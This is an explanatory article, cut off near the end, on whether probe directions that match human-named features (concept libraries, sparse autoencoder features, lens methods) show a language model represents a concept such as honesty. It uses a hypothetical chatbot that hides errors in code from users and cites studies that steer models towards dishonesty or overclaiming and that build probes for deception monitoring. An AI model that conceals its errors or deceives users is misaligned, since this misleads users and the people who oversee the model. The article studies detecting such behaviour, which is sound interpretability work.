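# Do probes that match human-named features show that a language model represents a concept?

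## What are probes and named feature bases?

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a neural network's internal activations. The label might be a word's part of speech, whether a statement is true, or whether a chatbot is deceiving its user. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to two 2015 papers in which researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers now also use probes on large language models, partly to look for deception and other unwanted behaviour. A trained linear probe also gives a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can compare with directions that already have human names, such as "honesty" or "deference". A named feature basis is any set of directions with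 human-readable names used for this comparison, even if it is not a basis in the strict mathematical sense.

An auditor investigates a model for hidden or unwanted goals, beliefs or behaviour, often before its release. Suppose an auditor collects 400 conversations in which a chatbot has made an error in a piece of code and the user then asks whether the code works. The chatbot admits the error in 200 of its replies and hides it in the other 200. She trains a probe to tell the two groups apart and finds that the probe's direction resembles one listed as "honesty" in a published collection. She wants to conclude that the model represents honesty. Whether she can depends on what it takes for a model to represent a concept, and on how closely the two directions would resemble each other by chance. To answer either question, she needs to know what these directions are.

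### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers (a vector) that the model computes for a token at a given layer, typically several thousand numbers long. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, much of this research concerns the residual stream: the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

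$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention module (Attn) moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Ignoring some rescaling steps, the vector at layer 20 is the token's initial embedding plus everything that twenty layers have added. The auditor can hope to find something about honesty at a single token, such as the last token of a reply, because the attention modules may have brought in information from the faulty code, the user's question and the reply.

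The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no special status. One could rotate the coordinate system and preserve the computation, as Barez and colleagues explain, so researchers look for concepts along arbitrary directions rather than in single entries. The assumption behind this search is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space, such that the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present when the model processes a text $x$, and such that adding or subtracting $\phi$ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. On a strong version, this is the best description of every concept, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

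$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

On a weaker version of the hypothesis, only some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues take the success of linear probes across many models and concepts as support for this version. They also list counterexamples, including features that several interacting subspaces represent jointly, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a law.

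A related idea, the superposition hypothesis, holds that models encode more concepts than their vectors have entries. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that encodes more than $d$ concepts must use some directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If the hypothesis is right, directions for unrelated concepts will often overlap slightly.

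Researchers also intervene on directions. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Ablation means removing a direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it. With $\hat{v}$ for the direction scaled to length one, the simplest forms are

$$h \mapsto h + \alpha\hat{v} \quad\text{(steering)}, \qquad h \mapsto h - (h^\top\hat{v})\,\hat{v} \quad\text{(ablation)}$$

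where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. After ablation the activation has no component left along $\hat{v}$, and every perpendicular component is unchanged.

### Learning a direction from labelled texts

In Belinkov's formal account, a probing experiment involves a model, which turns a text into an activation at some layer, and a separate classifier, which predicts a property from that activation. Researchers train the classifier after the model and leave the model unchanged. If the classifier predicts the property better than chance on new examples, the property is decodable from the activations.

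A linear probe gives each activation $h$ a score $w^\top h + b$. The weight vector $w$, called the probe direction, points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. There are three common ways to obtain a probe direction.

The auditor uses logistic regression. She sets $y_i = 1$ if reply $i$ admits the error and $y_i = 0$ if it hides it, turns the score into a probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h_i + b)})$, and lets an optimiser find the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

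$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ keeps the weights small. This matters because, with 400 replies and several thousand weights, many directions would separate the two groups perfectly. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained such probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They rescaled the activations to zero mean and unit variance, then trained the probes with $\lambda = 10$.

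Ridge regression treats the label as a number, say $+1$ for admitting and $-1$ for hiding, and fits it by least squares with the same kind of penalty:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i (w^\top h_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top y$$

Here the rows of $H$ are the activations with their overall mean subtracted, $y$ is the list of labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. A single calculation gives the solution, without step-by-step optimisation.

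The difference-in-means vector is simpler still. It is the mean activation on texts that show a concept minus the mean on texts that show its opposite:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Ridge regression and difference in means are closely related. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the term $H^\top y$ in the ridge solution is proportional to $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. Ridge regression therefore takes the difference in means and gives less weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. When $\lambda$ is very large, this correction vanishes and the two methods give the same direction.

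Suppose activations had only two uncorrelated coordinates, one that tracks candour and one that tracks the length of the reply. On average, admissions exceed concealments by 1 on both coordinates, but within each group the candour coordinate has a variance of 1 and the length coordinate a variance of 4. The difference-in-means vector is $(1, 1)$. Ridge regression with a small penalty, fitted to the same replies, gives a direction proportional to $(1, \tfrac{1}{4})$, about 31 degrees away from the difference-in-means vector.

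Researchers can also find a direction using matched pairs of texts. They take the difference between the two activations in each pair, then find the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. The sign of that direction is arbitrary, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes, so researchers need labelled examples to determine which end means "more of the concept".

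All these formulas take one vector per example, but a reply has many tokens, so the auditor uses the last token. Bajwa and Poesio compared this with averaging the probe's score over tokens and with a learned weighting of tokens. They also restricted which tokens the probe could use. Their deception data, perhaps the closest published match to the auditor's, consist of true statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words from each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and gave the probe only the rest of the statement, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in their printed example. A probe with access to the instruction could have simply detected the word "honest".

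### Where the names come from

So far, the auditor's direction has only the name implied by her labels. For comparison, she needs directions that someone or something has named independently. The main kinds of named feature basis differ in how they pair names with directions.

To build a concept library, researchers choose and name the concepts in advance, then derive a direction for each from contrasting texts. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built one with 1,036 entries, all of which they considered relevant to AI safety. For each entry, they wrote a short description of a concept and its opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without doing it). A language model then invented a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each pole, keeping everything else as constant as possible. Repeating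 this across five languages, ten genres and two story-writing models gave 1,000 stories per pole. The researchers ran the stories through the model under study, averaged the residual-stream activations over all tokens after the first 50, and subtracted one pole's average from the other's, so the direction is again a difference in means. Generating all of the stories, about two million, cost roughly $500.

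Scherbakov and colleagues insist that a direction is defined by a pair, not a single word. Their example is "calm". Contrasting it with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, gives a vector that largely tracks pleasant against unpleasant feeling. Contrasting it with "anxious" isolates something more specific. "Honesty" has the same difficulty, because its opposite might be lying, overclaiming or evasion. The library has a class of 19 pairs on truthfulness and deception, and elsewhere contrasts "intellectual honesty about limits" with "overclaiming". In a steering example using this last pair, a user asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to argue for its own superiority. Pushing the activations towards overclaiming produced a boast of being "the ultimate genius", while pushing them the other way produced an offer to discuss the model's capabilities and limitations.

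With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the direction comes first and the name afterwards. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. An encoder first computes how active each dictionary entry $i$ is for an activation $x$:

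$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so an entry is either off or positively active. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the entries' directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

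The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active entries, so most entries stay at zero. Some later designs enforce sparsity more directly. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ largest values for each activation, and JumpReLU SAEs zero out any value below its entry's learned threshold.

An SAE feature is one entry in the dictionary. It has a direction, $d_i$, and the encoder determines when it is active. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals.

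An SAE feature is at first just a numbered entry in a list. To name it, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or a language model reads them and writes a short description, called the feature label. If the strongest examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the label is "Golden Gate Bridge". *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that automating this step allows researchers to interpret SAE dictionaries at scale. For a handful of features, Templeton and colleagues checked the description by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well it fitted the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). They also found features for lying and deception, but warned against inferring much from their existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

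The model's own vocabulary provides a set of directions that already have names. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies the residual-stream vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each possible next token. Each row is a direction named by its token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations $h_\ell$ of earlier layers, computing $W_U h_\ell$, although those activations may be organised quite differently from the final ones.

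*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, introduced a correction for this called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the method measures how a small change in the residual stream alters the final-layer vectors at the same and later tokens, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix $J_\ell$. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ serve as named directions for that layer. The row for "honest" is the direction that, on average across contexts, most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Even so, it has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same activation can be described in terms of them in many ways.

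### What the auditor has already chosen

In Belinkov's notation, a probe's performance depends explicitly on the probe, the model and the data used to train each of them. The auditor's match also depends on the named directions. By the time she finds a match, she has decided at least the following.

| Choice | What the auditor did | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Replies to a user who asks about faulty code | True statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive (Bajwa and Poesio) |
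| Labels | Admits the error or hides it | Also count truthful replies in which there was no error to admit |
| Layer | Layer 20 of 32 | The layer at which a probe scores best in cross-validation |
| Token position | Last token of the reply | An average, or a learned weighting, over the whole reply |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression | Ridge regression or difference in means |
| Set of names | A concept library | A labelled SAE dictionary, or the model's vocabulary |

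Bajwa and Poesio defined five probes by combining two ways of learning a direction with different ways of pooling tokens. Fitting all five at each of their model's 32 layers would give 160 candidate directions from one set of labelled texts. The set of names determines which answers are possible. If the auditor's library had contained an entry for "apology" and none for "honesty", a different name would have ranked first.

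## What would it take for a model to represent a concept?

The auditor's probe separates replies that admit an error from replies that hide it, and its direction resembles one named "honesty". If she says that the model represents honesty, she could mean at least four things, which vary in strength and require different evidence.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that honesty is decodable. The auditor can establish this without any named directions by testing her probe on replies she left out of its training.

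A stronger claim is that the signal is specific to honesty. Replies that admit an error probably also contain more apologies and more corrected code, so a probe that detected apologies would score well on her data. To rule this out, she needs examples in which honesty and apology don't occur together, such as a curt admission, or a reply that apologises for the confusion and then insists that the broken code works.

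A still stronger claim is that the model uses the signal, so that its reply would be different if the signal were different. The evidence for this comes from interventions on activations, such as steering and ablation, and high probe accuracy can't replace it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also found a gap between decodability and the training objective when they followed 12 concepts, such as part of speech, through the training of two small models. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes within the subspace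 a probe had found for each concept. Decodability usually rose throughout training, but for several concepts this sensitivity peaked and then fell.

The strongest claim is that the signal can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* uses this possibility of error to distinguish representation from information.

Smoke carries information about a fire. Information in this sense is always true, as that 2025 paper explains, whereas a representation can be false. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty, known as the disjunction problem. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the activation that dogs normally trigger. If an activation means whatever causes it, this one means "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is correct even when a horse triggers it. Calling this an error requires an account of what the activation is for, which depends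 partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

A match with a named direction is mainly evidence about specificity. The library's directions come from different texts, so a quirk of the auditor's own data, such as corrected code, is unlikely to produce a strong match. But a feature that accompanies the concept in both sets of texts could still produce one. For example, if honest characters apologise more in both the library's stories and the auditor's texts, the two directions may agree because both track apology. Finding a match doesn't involve intervening on the model or examining cases where the signal is wrong, so it gives no direct evidence that the model uses the signal or that the signal can misrepresent.

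### Why "the information is there" says little

Decodability sounds like a discovery about the model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that with a powerful enough probe it is a foregone conclusion. They treated probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

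Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activations, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected log loss, $H_q(T\mid R)$, is never smaller than it. The probe therefore gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

The auditor's two labels are equally common, so the label's entropy, $H(T)$, is 1 bit. If her probe has an expected loss of 0.3 bits on new replies, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. If a larger probe lowers the expected loss to 0.1 bits, they carry at least 0.9 bits. On this account, researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex, and it makes no sense to worry that the probe has merely "learned the task".

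The trouble comes from the upper limit. The model computes its activations from the text $S$, and processing a text cannot add information about it. If every text also produces different activations, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the text, so processing loses nothing either:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

The two quantities must be equal. If a reader can always tell from a conversation whether the chatbot admitted the error, the activations contain the full 1 bit, and the auditor knows this before she trains a probe.

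Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts produce different activations in BERT, an earlier language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current chatbots. If training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps, two different prompts give different final activations at the last token with probability one. The proof assumes smooth components and does not cover rounded weights, and one can build exceptions by hand, such as by giving two tokens the same embedding. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations. The theorem also holds before training, so a network with random weights carries as much information about the auditor's labels as a finished chatbot does.

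The usual reply is that it matters how easily one can extract the information. An encrypted letter contains everything its author wrote, but few people can read it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws the same distinction for the input text, which the activations determine uniquely but which is hard to compute efficiently. Ease of extraction also matters inside the model. Attention modules and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual-stream vector by a matrix (after some rescaling), so they can pick up a linearly encoded property immediately but may be unable to perform the computation of a large non-linear probe.

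Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a reasonable goal for probing, and their results illustrate why it is needed. They compared how well BERT and fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context, predict parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations cannot carry less information than the word alone. But in six of the languages, the estimate for BERT was about the same as for fastText or slightly lower, because probes trained on limited data could not extract all the information. They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough.

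A linear probe's success is therefore more informative than a large network's, provided that the probe has not memorised its examples. Researchers check for memorisation with control tasks that use random labels. Even when a probe passes this check, its success does not show whether the model uses what the probe found. Belinkov cites one study in which models tended to rely on properties that were easier to extract, and another in which the properties that probes decoded well were not the ones that mattered when researchers trained the model further.

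### Criteria for representation and belief

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests on activations. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it.

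A successful probe is enough to show information. Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the downstream layers decode the activations. Harding's solution is to train several successful probes of kinds that those layers could plausibly implement, and to treat them as stand-ins. The researcher then looks for a change $a$ to the activation $h$ that makes every stand-in $g_Z$ less certain about the property $Z$, while probes $g_Y$ for other properties give almost the same predictions as before:

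$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The first expression compares the uncertainty of a probe's prediction before and after the change. The second measures how much the other probes' predictions shift. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information about $Z$. Without the second condition, the auditor might remove an "honesty" direction, also damage the model's ability to handle code, and mistake the result for evidence about honesty.

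To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead changes the activation to make the stand-ins' predictions more accurate, and checks whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

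No experiment can control for every other property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree. She also accepts that when two properties are closely correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which one the model represents. If no intervention on the auditor's chatbot could change candour without changing apology, the name "honesty" would be no more correct than "apology".

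Philosophers disagree about the third criterion, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts criteria close to information and use but rejects misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find the criterion redundant for their purposes, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

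Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal state counts as a belief. With people, we can infer beliefs from the bets they choose, but a language model cannot collect winnings. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false, and they set four standards for such a state, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Accuracy is not enough, because the true statements in a test set of settled facts are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so the values could track either of those properties instead. Coherence requires a claim and its negation to receive opposite values, and a rephrased claim to keep the same value. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published type of probe that classified statements of common facts with over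 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negations.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly pragmatic, since researchers could not use a truth signal they had to find again for every topic. They also report some weak evidence that models do not meet it. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that positively and negatively phrased statements about cities had different truth directions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) raises a further difficulty, although its experiments covered few conversations and could not readily verify that the model used the representations.

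Finally, use requires the state to guide the model's output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If someone pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should choose the newspaper.

### Truth, honesty as a topic and the model's own honesty

Applying these criteria to honesty requires first deciding what the model is supposed to represent. It might represent that a statement is true, that a speaker is honest, or that it is itself being honest. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, define dishonesty as output that is inconsistent with the model's internal belief, and distinguish this from asserting something false. The three can come apart:

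| What the chatbot does | Is the claim about the code true? | Is a character honest? | Is the chatbot honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices an error and reports it | Yes | No character | Yes |
| Notices an error and says the code works | No | No character | No |
| Overlooks an error and says the code works | No | No character | Yes |
| Thinks sound code is broken but says it works | Yes | No character | No |
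| Writes a requested story in which a programmer lies about a bug | No | No | Yes |

The auditor meant to collect only the first two kinds of reply. In those, truth and the chatbot's honesty always go together, so her probe could have learned either. The chatbot may never have noticed the error in some of the 200 "concealments", which would put them in the third row.

Truth is the easiest of the three to test. The auditor can label statements by checking the facts, see whether the signal flips under negation, and intervene to see whether the model's answers get worse. Passing these tests would not show that the model is honest, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform or to deceive. For example, a chatbot needs to keep track of its errors to hide them well.

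A concept library built from stories probably comes closer to capturing a speaker's honesty, since the texts describe characters. To show that a signal is specific to honesty, a researcher could compare liars with characters who say the same false things in good faith. If the model uses the signal, changing it should alter how a story continues, perhaps whether a friend later feels betrayed. The model would misrepresent a con man if it treated him as an honest trader and continued the story accordingly. None of this requires the model itself to be honest. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the corresponding point about emotions: when a model represents fear, the fear may belong to someone in a story, the person it is talking to or a persona.

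The model's own honesty is the hardest to test because it is a relation between what the model believes and what it writes, so the auditor cannot label examples from the text alone. She first needs evidence that meets the standards for belief to show that the chatbot believed the code was faulty. She then needs an intervention that changes whether the chatbot's claims follow its beliefs while leaving the predictions of truth probes unchanged. Even that might reveal only a mechanism that produces concealment without describing the chatbot's conduct. Such a mechanism could not misdescribe that conduct, so it would not represent honesty on Harding's criteria, though an auditor would still very much want to find it.

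An experiment by Golechha and Dao shows how easily the senses can be confused. They added a "dishonesty" direction to the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small early chatbot. In one example, a user who had taken credit for a colleague's work asked whether to admit it, and the altered model advised against it. The model recommended dishonesty, but the example does not establish that the model was dishonest by Golechha and Dao's definition, which requires its advice to contradict what it believes.

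### When prediction is enough

These distinctions may not matter for some purposes. Wang and colleagues call the subspaces that their probes find "operational definitions" of concepts, and a deflationary view holds that monitoring needs nothing more. If the chatbot's operator wants to send suspicious conversations to a human reviewer, she needs to know how many concealments the probe detects, and how many false alarms it raises, on conversations like those the chatbot will have. If apologies reliably accompany admissions, an apology detector is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that trusting an AI system does not always require examining its internals, for instance when it estimates its own uncertainty reliably.

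This view is most convincing when a probe is used in conditions similar to those in which it was tested. The probes that failed on negated statements had looked accurate on statements without "not", and an apology detector would fail once the chatbot began to apologise while concealing errors. A deflationist can answer that more varied testing would solve this without a theory of representation, which is a fair answer for a monitor. But the auditor wants to draw conclusions about situations she has not tested and about what would happen if someone altered the direction, so she needs evidence of specificity and use. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) takes a similar position on its own results. It reports activations that predict how a model treats coherent and incoherent sentences, but says that using the word "concept" would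 require generalisation to new rule systems, robustness across domains and models, and a causal role in the model's judgements.

### Concepts that do not fit a single direction

So far, the auditor has looked for one direction. Suppose instead that honesty is spread equally over four perpendicular directions, for candour about errors, sources, uncertainty and motives. A direction that combines all four equally has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with each of them. If the auditor ablates one of the four, the other three may keep the chatbot's behaviour almost the same, and she may wrongly conclude that the chatbot does not use the concept.

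Linear probes can completely miss a concept that is encoded non-linearly. For example, one coordinate might be $+1$ for honest and $-1$ for dishonest replies about code, with the signs reversed for replies about medicine, while a second coordinate is $+1$ for code and $-1$ for medicine. The product of the two coordinates is then $+1$ for every honest reply and $-1$ for every dishonest one. But with equal numbers of each kind of reply, honest and dishonest replies have the same average on both coordinates. Difference in means, ridge regression and logistic regression would all give these coordinates zero weight, so the auditor would find no direction to compare with the library's. Ablation can also leave a non-linearly encoded property in place. Harding discusses a method that removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe succeeds, and notes that a non-linear probe can still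 recover the property afterwards.

Allowing non-linear methods everywhere creates the opposite problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a family of causal tests for whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers use a map to locate the algorithm's variables in the activations, swap a variable's value between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence, non-linear maps achieved perfect scores even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the map's complexity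 provided information about the model that the score did not.

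## How is a learned direction compared with named ones, and what match would chance give?

The auditor has her probe direction $w$ and a library of named directions $u_1,\dots,u_N$, one of which is "honesty". Researchers measure the match between such directions in four main ways. These measures can give conflicting results, and each has its own chance level.

### Four measures of match

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and a named one:

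$$\cos(w,u_i)=\frac{w^\top u_i}{\|w\|\,\|u_i\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a learned direction and a named one is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The auditor calculates it for every named direction and ranks the names. The squared cosine is the share of the learned direction's squared length that lies along the named one, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained. Because each name is compared separately, a learned direction that resembles "deference" will also score well on any name that overlaps with deference.

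Sparse regression fits several names at once. With $\hat w$ and the $u_i$ scaled to length one, it minimises

$$\Big\|\hat w-\sum_i\beta_i u_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

The penalty sets most of the weights $\beta_i$ to zero. A greedy version picks the named direction with the largest cosine similarity to the learned direction and subtracts its contribution. It then picks the best match for the remainder, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has used a fixed number of named directions. In an informal experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, a method of this kind used two SAE features to describe a direction for refusing requests. One of those features seemed to respond mostly to apologies.

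Regressing the learned direction on the named ones credits each name only with what the others do not explain, but the weights are unstable when names are near-synonyms. Suppose the directions for "honesty" and "truthfulness" have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, and the learned direction has cosines of 0.60 and 0.61 with them. Regression without a penalty gives weights of −0.20 for honesty and 0.80 for truthfulness. Swapping the two cosines, a change of only 0.01 in each, would swap the weights.

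Skipping the regression and feeding the learned direction to an SAE's encoder as if it were an activation gives a misleading result. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains why. A difference between two activations is much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on, and it lacks the components they all share. Even a vector of zeros activates every feature whose encoder bias $b_i$ is positive. Lengthening the difference vector does not restore the shared components. Since the encoder's feature values are never negative, its output also cannot show that a direction points away from a feature.

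The third measure avoids this problem by running the SAE on ordinary activations and training the probe on the feature values $f_i(x)$. The probe's score is $\sum_i\beta_i f_i(x)+b$, and a penalty again removes most features. The researcher can read the labels of those that remain, then use the decoder directions $d_i$ to turn the weights back into one direction in activation space:

$$v=\sum_i\beta_i\,d_i$$

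In a 2026 example on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, a programmer built a probe from 64 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair about AI or computers and the other about people or older technology. The probe kept 82 of about 16,000 features. It classified every training sentence correctly and 88.5 per cent of the validation sentences, which is consistent with 23 correct out of 26. The largest weight, 0.047, went to a feature labelled as references to innovation and technology development. The eighth largest in size, −0.016, went to one labelled as fortune cookies and superstitions. These are unrelated to computers, so the label may be wrong, or the feature may have helped to separate these particular sentences by accident. Such accidents are likely when a probe can choose from so many features and has so few texts.

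For the fourth measure, the auditor lists the $k$ SAE features that best match her probe direction and the $k$ that best match the library's "honesty" direction, then counts how many appear on both lists. This can miss a real match if the SAE has several nearly identical features for honesty, since the two lists may contain different ones.

### What random directions would give

The usual chance level is a random-direction null, which is the distribution of matches that random directions would give. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a uniformly random one has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. For the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of a typical small model, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the auditor chose the name "honesty" before seeing any matches, a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative, would be significant at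 the conventional 5 per cent level.

But she chose it after searching a list for the best match, so she needs to know how good the best match would be by chance. The table gives values for random names in 4,096 dimensions, ignoring sign. The list sizes correspond to one pre-chosen name, the concept library of Scherbakov and colleagues, a common SAE dictionary size, and the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues.

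| Names searched | Average best match | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 1,036 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| 16,384 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| 34 million | 0.088 | 0.094 |

The chance level rises slowly because large random cosines are so rare. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, a paper on removing knowledge from language models, give a bound for a random direction and any one concept direction:

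$$P\big(|\cos|>\epsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $N$ gives a bound for the best match among $N$ names, however much the names overlap. For 16,384 names, this bound puts the 5 per cent level at 0.081, a little above the value in the table. The auditor should also count the probes she tried. If she had searched all 160 combinations of probe and layer described earlier, the average best match with 16,384 random names would be at most about 0.08.

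A match can be far above chance and still small. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero in this space, but the named direction accounts for only 1 per cent of the learned direction's squared length.

For regression, the natural measure is the share of the learned direction's squared length that the named directions can together reconstruct. Random directions score much higher on this measure. In a 4,096-dimensional space, any 4,096 linearly independent directions can reconstruct every vector exactly, including pure noise, and most SAE dictionaries are large enough to do this. A library of 1,036 random directions reconstructs about a quarter of any vector's squared length ($1{,}036/4{,}096$).

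Even with a limit on the number of names, the match expected by chance can be substantial if the names are selected to fit. Fifty random names chosen in advance capture 1.2 per cent of a random vector's squared length. The 50 with the largest cosines out of 16,384, fitted jointly, capture about 12 per cent. A greedy search captures roughly 13 per cent, and searching every possible set of 50 would be expected to capture at most about a fifth. At 13 per cent, the rebuilt vector has a cosine of 0.36 with the original, even though every name is random. An auditor who reports a 50-name description therefore needs to run the same search on a random dictionary of the same size.

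For rankings, two unrelated lists of $k$ names from a set of $N$ share $k^2/N$ names on average. For lists of 50 names from a set of 16,384, the average is 0.15, and two or more shared names would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. For lists of 50 names from the library of 1,036, the average is 2.4, so two shared names would not be evidence of a match.

### Why activations need a stricter null

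Uniform random directions are not a fair comparison, because directions that come from real activations are spread unevenly through the space even when they have nothing to do with the concept.

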